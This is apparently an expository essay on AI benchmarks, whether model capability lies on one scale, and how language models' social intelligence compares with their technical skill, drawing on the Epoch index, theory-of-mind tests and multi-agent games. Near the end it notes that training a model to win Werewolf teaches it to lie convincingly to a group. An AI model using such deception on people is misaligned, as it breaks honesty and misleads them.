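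Brain scans also suggest that social and technical thinking are partly separate. In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people while they read stories about false beliefs and stories about out-of-date photographs. An area towards the back of the brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, was more active during the stories about beliefs. Hard problems of almost any kind activate what the neuroscientist John Duncan calls the multiple-demand network, which lies mostly elsewhere, in the frontal and parietal lobes.

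Activity in a brain area during a task does not show that the task requires that area. Part of the inner surface of the frontal lobes is usually active when people think about minds, but a patient known as G.T., who had extensive damage there, still did well on theory-of-mind tests. Other patients whose brain injuries made them fail a false-belief test also tended to fail an equivalent test about an outdated photograph, so they may have lost a more general ability to keep track of beliefs or images that no longer match reality.

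The best evidence for overlap comes from a 2014 study by Aron Barbey, Roberto Colom and Jordan Grafman of 152 people with localised brain injuries. Patients with lower general intelligence also tended to have lower emotional intelligence, and damage to many of the same frontal, temporal and parietal regions was associated with low scores on both. This makes it unlikely that social ability works entirely on its own. But the emotional intelligence test, like IQ tests, relied partly on written questions. An injury can also cut the connections between regions, so damage to one bundle of fibres could impair two abilities even if the brain carries them out in different places.

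Adults with brain injuries had usually learned their social and technical skills before the injury, so their cases show what people need to use a skill, not what they need to learn it. The three scientists are better evidence about learning, because they had social difficulties from childhood and still learned mathematics, physics and programming, though with help from teachers and books.

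## Whether AI benchmark scores fall on one scale

Researchers compare AI models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as programming problems or chemistry exam questions. They can analyse the scores the way psychologists analyse people's test scores, treating each model as a test-taker. Models that lead on one benchmark tend to lead on others too. If their abilities were unrelated, a model that beat a rival at mathematics would lose to it at programming about half the time.

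Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how more than a dozen benchmarks ranked the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Part of this agreement comes from the mix of old and new models. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, one of Epoch's benchmarks covers models released from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model would outscore a 2019 model on almost any test. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering models with such a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly with one another.

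### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers write harder benchmarks once models master the old ones, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may never have taken the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts them on one scale anyway. Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks, and uses models that have taken several of them to work out how difficult each benchmark is. Gregory Lewis gives the formula in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*:

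**score = σ(α × (C − D))**

- C is the model's capability, the number that the index reports.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α (alpha) is a positive number for how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic curve, 1/(1 + *e*^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model should score 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

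An invented example shows how the index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common:

1. Model X scores 50% on an old benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Call this level 0.
2. Model Y scores 88% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on a new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 3.
3. Model Z takes only the new benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 3.

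Z is therefore three units above X. Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Epoch looks for the capabilities, difficulties and values of α that best fit all the scores. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Lewis notes that the index score of OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale.

The formula uses only one capability value for each model, so it would predict scores badly if many models were strong in some subjects and weak in others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the formula's predictions match the actual scores very well.

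### How much one dimension explains

Epoch also ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the index. The main component explained about half of the variation, which is within the usual range for human test scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to a plain average of the scores.

To check which components were more than chance, Epoch compared them with components from random data of the same shape. The main component was far larger than any of the random ones, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored high on the second component, which Epoch named "Claudiness", were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but less good at understanding videos and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

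Many models had no scores on many of the benchmarks, so Epoch filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. This probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are, because a score estimated from similar models can't reflect a model's unusual strength or weakness.

Other analyses, using fewer benchmarks, have found a main dimension that explains more of the variation. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) factor-analyzed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard exam, to 0.94 for expert science questions. Loadings for human tests vary much more, and were as low as 0.31 in the batteries that Johnson and colleagues compared.

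Krakauer found an even larger share, 90%, using 19 models and five benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and expert science. Krakauer then removed the effect of release dates by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below it. The main component still accounted for 77% of what remained, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. The general improvement in newer models therefore explains some of the pattern, but not most of it.

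Krakauer also asked whether the main component is getting weaker, using four of the benchmarks and grouping models by when they came out:

| Period | Models | Share of the main component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, language models trained to work through long intermediate steps before they answer. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension is emerging that separates deep reasoning from broad recall. But the main component's 64% share of the variation comes from only four models. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the main component would still account for about 60% of the variation on average. Krakauer acknowledges that no significance test is possible with so few models.

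The fall from 92% to 80% is based on slightly more data. Krakauer attributes it to developers specialising in different things. The newer models scored close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, which could also explain the fall, because chance differences between scores matter more when the scores are bunched together.

Krakauer also sees signs that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. After the main component was subtracted from the scores on the five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. This average is not evidence of a trade-off, because the subtraction alone would make it about −0.25. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so subtracting the main component was almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average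 on one benchmark must be below it on others.

### One ability or many budgets

Epoch AI describes two kinds of world in which benchmark scores would rise together. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve every ability.

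Suppose one developer spends 10 million dollars on each of mathematics, programming and vision, a second spends 20 million on each, and a third spends 30 million on each. If each ability rises in proportion to the money spent on it, the models' scores on all three will correlate perfectly. A single component will then account for all the variation, even though the abilities share only the developer's budget.

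If one of the developers moves money from vision to programming, a second component appears. Epoch suspects that Claudiness arose in roughly this way. Anthropic concentrated on models that can program and carry out long tasks. It did not make a similar effort on advanced mathematics, and its models were not exceptional at it.

Epoch regards this as only slight evidence for the contingent world. It is more persuaded by developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if one ability carried over to everything. But training on this data may improve other abilities too. The history of AI has examples of both worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, whereas early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

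A more direct test would be to give models an unusual kind of task and see whether their scores on it follow their general capability. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what developers put in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, and compared the results with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Overall scores on the three tests correlated with that average at 0.86, which suggests that one general ability underlies both. But scores on one of the tests, a set of picture puzzles about completing patterns, correlated with it at only 0.09. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so it is unclear whether the puzzles are an exception.

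In a deep world, a model that becomes much better at mathematics should also become better at understanding people, whereas in a contingent world that would happen only if its developer also worked on social intelligence.

### Adding people to the scale

The index ranks models fairly well against one another, but it fails when people are included. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as the early versions of Chollet's ARC. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test for experts, skilled people without the relevant training score about 22%, which is no better than guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern, and the best score about 95% on the science test.

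The index's formula cannot reproduce this pattern, whatever numbers are used in it. The formula predicts that if a model and a person differ in capability, the more capable one will score higher on every benchmark. Chance could reverse the order on some benchmarks, but these differences are far too large for that. One attempt to add people to a single scale had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

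The formula also assumes that each benchmark is equally difficult for everyone. Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models with eleven people on two of their tests. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already known to be empty. People mostly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, and scored almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest version with images.

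Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another on which versions of the tests were hard. For the other eight, agreement with people was close to zero or negative.

In September 2026, researchers published an extension of the index that gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has four weights, which determine how much each ability counts towards the score. A person can then have a high value for puzzles and a low one for science, while a model has the reverse. The researchers fitted nine groups of people alongside the models, from average people to committees of experts, and named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

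- Fluid intelligence, for abstract puzzles.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning, for expert questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry.
- Agentic capabilities, for long tasks such as fixing software.
- Legacy question answering, for older tests that most recent models never took.

The four-axis version predicts scores left out of the fit far better than the single scale does. It leads by about 1,000 points, give or take about 33, on a standard statistical measure of prediction. This is strong evidence that people and models together don't fit on one axis. Models alone may need fewer than four axes, since some of the gain probably comes from adding people and the puzzles they find easy.

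The evidence for these particular four axes is much weaker. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, so the method has to estimate four abilities from about six scores for the average test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that a new version of a model is usually better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently from the other six.

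In most of the runs, the best models in August 2026 beat every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average people but were still behind experts. The models led in science partly because these benchmarks reward wide knowledge, and few human experts know every branch of a field.

The gap on puzzles has since narrowed further. In a newer version of ARC, the player has to explore unfamiliar environments. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this version in the standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to the model's provider. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

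The crossing between people and models on abstract puzzles may therefore be temporary. A model that scored higher than people on all four axes would rank above them under any weighting of these abilities. But models passed most people on expert science questions years before they did on puzzles, so they did not reach "human level" at a single moment.

### How much a point is worth

Lewis accepts that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but denies that they can show how much better. A person who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not necessarily 50% better. To say that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, one needs a unit that represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale.

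The index appears to have such a unit, but Lewis argues that it comes from the logistic curve. If α is 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 73% to 88% or from 88% to 95%. The scores don't show that these steps are equal. Other curves can fit the data about as well and would give different distances. If we assume only that a more capable model should score higher, and not that every benchmark follows the same curve, the data determine only the order of the models.

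How fast AI seems to be improving depends on the unit of measurement. Another popular measure, the "time horizon" estimated by the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes are the right unit of capability, the 426-minute gain between these two versions was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. On the Epoch index, progress looks steadier. Lewis thinks the two graphs show essentially the same thing in different units.

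The benchmarks also change. Progress on the index seems to have sped up in 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Researchers were also introducing many new benchmarks of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning at the time, which separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Lewis suggests that the new benchmarks happened to test what the new models were good at, which could make steady progress look like an acceleration. He calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

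These doubts matter more for claims about the distances between scores than for claims about their order. Someone choosing between two models mainly needs the order, and Lewis finds that replacing the index with a simple ranking makes little difference overall, since the two correlate at about 0.97. But the idea that the human range is a short stretch of the ladder of intelligence depends on distances, which the index can't provide even among models.

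### Close rivals and real work

A dimension that explains most of the differences among all models may explain little of the difference between two of the best. Similarly, height and weight correlate well among people of all ages, but the taller of two professional basketball players is often the lighter.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index and scored a record 170 on the mathematics version. Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version. As with agents A and B, which of the two is more capable overall depends on the mix of tests. A few more programming benchmarks in the overall index might have reversed the order.

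Benchmarks also leave out much of what people do at work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say this is partly because most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train models for the test, as schools coach pupils for the SAT. Epoch therefore gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The models had to gather background information and use tools. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% on average.

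In November 2026, Epoch reported that two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tied at the top of the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

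A gap of 17 points between models with nearly the same index score suggests that the index doesn't measure some ability that matters at work. But the tasks all came from one research organisation, and people had to judge the results, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere. The unmeasured ability may also not be social. For example, choosing the most important result from a table takes judgement, but it doesn't necessarily require understanding another person.

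### Few tests of understanding people

Hardly any of the tests in these analyses measure social ability. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". Of the 18 benchmarks with the most weight in the two components Epoch found, none mainly tests how well a model understands people. The closest is probably The Agent Company, in which a model works at a simulated firm and sometimes has to get information from simulated colleagues.

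Krakauer's five benchmarks include no social test, and the four-axis version has no social axis. Of the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed, the closest to a social test is τ-Bench, which tests models in conversations such as customer service. It has a loading of 0.82 on the main factor. This is weak evidence that social skill rises with the other abilities, because a model can also do well on τ-Bench by following the company's rules and using its software correctly.

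The large main component therefore shows that models' scores on mathematics, programming, science and computer use rise and fall together. It can't show whether social intelligence rises with them. The batteries that Johnson and colleagues compared also left out social intelligence, as did the meta-analysis of primate groups.

Adding one good social benchmark to the index would not change its scores much. In a plain average of 42 benchmarks, a model that scored zero on the only social one would lose at most 2.4 points out of 100. The index is not a plain average, but a single test would still have little influence on it. It would be more informative to report the social score separately and check how closely it follows the others.

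A model could therefore be weak with people and still tie for first place on the index. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This is a commentator's impression, not a controlled test.

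## Whether AI systems' social skill rises with their technical skill

The broad benchmark collections contain almost no tests of social intelligence, but researchers have tested it separately. Their results can show whether the models that are best at science and mathematics are also best at understanding people. Stronger models have usually also been trained on more text about people, so a more informative test is how a model's social skill changes when its developer trains it mainly on technical problems.

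The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and others from the spring of 2026. Many of the tests used models from 2024 and 2025. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 may well score higher, so the scores will go out of date faster than the evidence about which skills go together.

### Written questions about people

In 2023 and 2024, researchers argued about whether language models had a theory of mind. Michal Kosinski and others found that GPT-4 did nearly as well as people on false-belief tests. Tomer Ullman showed that a GPT-3 model passed the standard versions of these tests but failed after small changes that would not confuse a person.

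Leading models now make few mistakes on the standard false-belief stories. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave Sally and Anne stories to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model. All four answered the basic version correctly, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on a harder version about what one character thinks another believes. Familiarity may have helped, since the models' reasoning sometimes described the story as a classic false-belief test.

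De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories that use the same kinds of change as Ullman's. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Every model got this one wrong. Claude called it a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. It presumably overlooked that Adu would see the flower when he came back. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models fail because the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene.

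Recognizing other people's false beliefs is a small part of social intelligence. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes 137 questions about social situations in China, covering 11 areas such as managing relationships and learning from feedback. Each question offers three responses to a situation, and the test-taker ranks them from best to worst. An answer counts only if it matches the experts' ranking exactly, so a random guess is right one time in six.

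Five leading models averaged 75%, compared with 70% for 14 educated Chinese adults. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 79%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71%. The models' lead shows that they agree with experts about social situations slightly more often than ordinary educated people do, but not that they would handle those situations better.

The models did worst in communication, where they averaged 43% and the people averaged 52%. One question about a first meeting included bowing by 180 degrees as a possible response. Most of the people (71%) ranked this worst, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second every time, and GPT-5.5 explained that the bow expressed politeness.

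GPT-5.5 and Gemini had the highest overall scores but the lowest scores in communication, while Claude had the reverse. Qi and colleagues suggest that communication is a fairly independent skill that general progress may not improve. That is possible, but only 12 of the questions concern communication, so the gap between models and people is about one question, and the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 is less than two.

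### What reasoning training adds

Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming problems, because a computer can check the answers. If social intelligence is general intelligence applied to people, this training should also make models better at understanding people.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested this with nine models from 2024 and 2025 and three benchmarks. ToMBench has questions about beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions in short stories. ToMATO uses conversations between characters. HiToM's stories include deceptive characters, and its questions cover beliefs nested up to four deep, such as where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is.

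The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, from a model without reasoning to a related model with it. Each Qwen row compares the same model with reasoning off and on.

| Comparison | ToMBench | ToMATO | HiToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | +0.6 | −3.0 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | +2.1 | −0.5 | +14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | +3.8 | −3.3 | −14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.5 | −5.7 | −7.7 |
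| Qwen3-32B | +2.1 | −1.8 | +9.4 |

The reasoning models did better in every comparison on ToMBench and worse in every comparison on ToMATO, with mixed results on HiToM.

On HiToM, longer reasoning often seemed to lower scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69% at its highest. Qwen3-8B scored 48% with no limit on its reasoning, but 71% when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and made it answer. Gong and colleagues think this happens because a model can't check a guess about someone's thoughts the way it can check the steps of a calculation. They suggest that further thinking then raises more doubts, which can lead the model to replace a correct first answer.

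The format of the questions also mattered. A HiToM question can list 15 containers as possible answers, and the reasoning models tended to produce reasons for picking one of them instead of working through the story. Removing the list raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 55% to 69%. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 48% to 63% with reasoning switched on, but lowered it from 56% to 51% with reasoning switched off.

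A token limit may be a simpler explanation for the poor HiToM scores. The researchers limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, about 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English, wherever a model's settings allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on HiToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so in many cases the model may have reached the limit before giving an answer. Removing the options or stopping the reasoning early could help simply by letting the model finish.

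Another set of results supports this suspicion. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on eight social benchmarks with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on changed HiToM scores by no more than one point and raised the average across all eight benchmarks by one to three points. Reasoning therefore probably helps a little with written social questions, but far less than it has helped with mathematics and programming.

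The improvement may be in reliability. De Haan and colleagues tested Claude with its reasoning on and off. Excluding the flower story and one other that it failed either way, it scored 100% on the altered stories with reasoning and 70% without. In one of them, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, noting that Jake had packed the toys himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the model could already make the inference and that reasoning helped it do so more consistently.

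On some tests, greater consistency can look like a new ability. In FANToM, a benchmark about who knows what in a conversation, a model gets credit only if it answers every question of a given type about a story. A model that is right 90% of the time will get five questions in a row right only 59% of the time. If its accuracy on each question rises to 98%, it will get all five right 90% of the time.

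These results count against the idea that technical reasoning automatically brings social skill. If it did, a method that greatly improved mathematics should have improved theory of mind more than it did. But switching reasoning on and off mainly tests whether thinking for longer helps, and a model that lacks knowledge about people can't gain it by thinking. The DeepSeek comparison is closer to a test of technical training, but the limit on answer length may have distorted it.

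### Games against other models

Unlike answering questions about a story, live interaction requires dealing with others' reactions. To test models in this setting, *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten of them play 22 games against one another, with rules that decide who wins. The players were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven smaller models whose weights anyone can download. Each model got an Elo rating, which depends on whom it beats, as in chess.

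The models' overall ratings correlated at 0.79 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.89 with their scores on ToMBench. The correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.81 in games where some players secretly work against the rest, but −0.05 in economic games, where players bargain or trade.

The high correlations partly reflect how different the ten models are. The smallest has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a model that struggles to follow the rules will do badly at most games as well as at exams. The near-zero correlation is also uncertain, because the economic ratings are based on only two games, and with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.60.

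Some poor results in the economic games may come from a model's aims. In one game, two players divide a shared pot, and if one rejects the other's offer, both lose out. The rules reward finishing ahead of the opponent, but GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half. Many people would do the same, since a small share is better than nothing. GPT-4o rejected 78% of such offers.

Something similar happened in a smuggling game, in which a sheriff decides whether to inspect a merchant's bag and the merchant can offer a bribe. About 85% of the bags that came with a bribe held contraband. GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% of them and accepted the bribe for the rest. It gained money this way, but the smugglers gained more. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, inspected 84% of such bags and ranked first in the game.

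The clearest social failures were failures to keep a secret. In the game Chameleon, every player except one, the Chameleon, knows a secret word. Each informed player gives a clue meant to show the others that they know the word without revealing it to the Chameleon. In one game, all four informed players were copies of Qwen3-1.7B, and each gave the secret word itself, "sleet", as its clue.

GPT-5-mini never did that. When the secret word was "rugby", its players gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout". In the discussion afterwards, one of them told the group, which included the Chameleon, that all four clues pointed to rugby. GPT-5-mini revealed the word this way in 70% of its games, and GPT-4o did so in 96%. A caught Chameleon guessed the word in 63% of games where a player had named it, compared with 15% where nobody had. The prompt didn't warn the players that the Chameleon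 could read their messages, but the rules listed it as taking part in the discussion, so a player who kept track of who was listening would not have named the word.

Across ten models, skill at keeping secrets in Chameleon and a similar game correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM scores, but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. That would fit a social ability partly separate from general ability, as in the human test scores, although the sample is too small to establish it.

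### Understanding people and replying to them

Two studies suggest that language models are better at understanding people than at acting wisely with them.

*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) used 312 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app. Each ended with a message that was hard to answer, such as a sarcastic remark or a test of the other person's commitment. Eight models and one human expert, a graduate student with a background in psychology, analysed each situation and wrote a reply. Three annotators scored the results out of 10.

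Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the expert on working out the other person's motives (8.0 to 5.7) but slightly lower on its replies (5.9 to 6.4). Most of the other models scored at least a point below the expert on their replies. For every model and for the expert, the annotators more often preferred the reply written directly to the one written after a step-by-step analysis, so writing out an analysis first may make anyone's reply sound stiff.

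The comparison depends on a single expert, and the models wrote longer analyses, which may have earned them higher marks. The scoring guide also gave up to 10 points to a reply that took control of the conversation, and 5 to an adequate but defensive one. Someone who valued warmth more than control might have ranked the replies differently.

In *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), human annotators compared replies from 15 models in thousands of invented scenes. In one, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet in a café. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie has been working weekends during a reorganisation. The model writes what Alex thinks and what he says next. Annotators choose between two models' versions and explain their choice.

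Six of the ten most common themes in their comments were about what the character did, such as whether he calmed a conflict or saw a problem through. Complaints outnumbered praise on nearly all of these six. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often notice social cues but fail to act on them usefully. This resembles EVR, the patient who could suggest sensible responses to social situations but managed his own life badly. Each model wrote only one reply per scene, though, so the study can't show whether a model would have repaired a clumsy remark later in the conversation.

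Wang and colleagues also describe social intelligence as "largely orthogonal to problem-solving abilities", meaning nearly unrelated to them. They point to pairs of models, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that perform similarly on science and programming but differ substantially in their votes. These pairs show that models with similar technical skill can differ in social skill, but the two skills could still be related across all models. The overall ranking suggests that they are, since GPT-5.1 was among the top three and three of the smaller models, including Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, came last.

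Social skill may not be a single scale in models or in people. Model rankings within one type of scene, such as romance or family life, were fairly stable when the researchers split the data in half, but they differed between types. The best model for playing a friend may therefore not be the best one for talking to strangers.

### Training on social problems

Training a model directly on social problems can raise its test scores quickly. Wu and colleagues wrote 800 multiple-choice questions about beliefs, emotions and intentions, with details meant to prevent shortcuts. People scored almost 90%. OpenAI's o3 scored 59%, although it had scored 88% on an easier theory-of-mind test.

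Wu and colleagues then trained two small versions of Qwen3 on 700 of the questions. They rewarded the models for choosing the right answer and for how they reasoned. The models had to notice the social cues, interpret them and work out the characters' goals before choosing a response, without inventing facts or repeating themselves. Other language models judged the reasoning.

The 4-billion-parameter version's average score on the eight social benchmarks rose from 58% to 69%. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 17 times as large, scored 61%. The smaller model did better on every benchmark except a test about white lies. An 8-billion-parameter version's average rose from 59% to 73%, above DeepSeek-R1's 71% but below o3's 74%.

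Nearly half of the 4-billion-parameter model's average gain came from one benchmark, SimpleToM, which tests whether a model uses information about a character's mind to predict the character's behaviour. The model's score on it rose from 54% to 93%. GPT-5's score rose from 74% to 99% with a prompt about the characters' mental states and no further training. On this benchmark, the training may mostly have taught the small models to consider characters' mental states, which larger models can do when prompted.

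Even so, training on 700 questions raised these models' social scores more than switching on reasoning did. This supports the view that social skill depends on social practice, at least for the skills that multiple-choice questions measure.

Training on social tasks may also improve technical skill. In *MARO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on murder-mystery games, in which one character is the murderer and the others question each other and vote on who did it. The method treats every move by the winning side as good and every move by the losing side as bad, with adjustments so that roles that win more easily don't dominate the training. Afterwards, the models typically scored 2.5 to 3.3 points higher on tests of mathematics and instruction-following. Games with more complicated plots led to larger gains in mathematics.

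It is doubtful that better social skill caused these gains. Another language model rated the trained models' conversation higher, but they did not always win more often. In the complicated games, trained players in every role except the murderer's won 43% of the time against an untrained murderer, while untrained players won 58%. Trained murderers did win more of these games, 53% compared with 42% for untrained ones. Long games also give practice in planning and following detailed rules, which could help with mathematics. To find out whether the social part mattered, researchers would need to train a similar model on an equally complicated game without other characters.

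Practice at one social game doesn't necessarily help with another. In a study by He et al., GPT-5-mini played ten games of Werewolves against itself and then wrote a strategy guide based on them. In this game, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to vote them out. With the guide in its prompt, GPT-5-mini won 67% of its games as the werewolves, up from 37%. Guides it wrote after playing other games gave no clear benefit on average. But a written guide is a weak form of learning, and training that changes the model itself might carry over better.

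### Why technical skill may be easier to train

Training by trial and error requires grading a very large number of attempts. A computer can grade a mathematical answer by comparing it with the right one, and a program by running it. But no program can determine whether someone said the right thing to a friend. Several different replies might be good, and the best evidence would be whether the two were still friends a year later.

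Developers can ask people to grade social replies, but this is slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues spent about $132,000 recruiting and training annotators and collected 17,676 votes, which works out to roughly $7.50 per vote. Language models are cheaper graders but much less accurate. On 152 comparisons where experts had agreed on a verdict, individual people matched it 84% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and three other models matched it 43% to 45% of the time.

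Training can tolerate some random grading mistakes because they tend to cancel out over many attempts, but consistent mistakes are worse because the model learns them. If the grader overvalues politeness, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did in the question about bowing, the model it trains will learn to be too polite.

Another option is to train only on social problems with answers that a computer can check. Wu and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions, and rewards for correct answers alone produced about 11 of the 14 points that their larger model gained. But a sensible answer to a multiple-choice question can count as wrong. In one ToMBench story, Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children on a playground. A model that answered before seeing the options suggested that the girls were agreeing to go to the park, which was reasonable but wasn't one of the options.

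Games also provide checkable results, since the rules decide who wins. He and colleagues suggest using these results as training rewards, but leave open whether this would produce broad improvement. Training a model to win can also teach it skills that people may not want in an assistant. A model that learns to win as a werewolf in the game Werewolf learns to lie convincingly to a group, and the game doesn't reward it for comforting a friend.

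Training on checkable answers can't fully explain the difference between technical and social skill. Language models had already learned a great deal about people from ordinary text before this training. Some technical work is also hard to check, such as picking out the most important findings in research, which models often failed to do in Epoch's work tasks. If reasoning training works best where answers can be checked, it should improve a model's answers to the social question about Sally's marble more easily than its technical judgment about which experiment to run.

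## Whether a system could speed up science without theory of mind

If technical skill is easier to train than social skill, developers may build systems that are excellent at science but poor with people. In the extreme case, a system would have no theory of mind, meaning it would never represent what anyone believes or wants. Whether it could still speed up science depends on how much of the research it has to do.

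Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, argued that AI could transform science without matching people at everything. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, imagined a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. It would be one system, or a collection of systems, that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. His argument runs roughly as follows:

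1. New ideas depend on people, and the number of people grows slowly.
2. PASTA systems could copy themselves, so the number of researchers could grow much faster.
3. If some of their ideas were about making more or better PASTA systems, progress would feed on itself.
4. A system could do all this without being able to do everything people do, so something narrower than artificial general intelligence would be enough.

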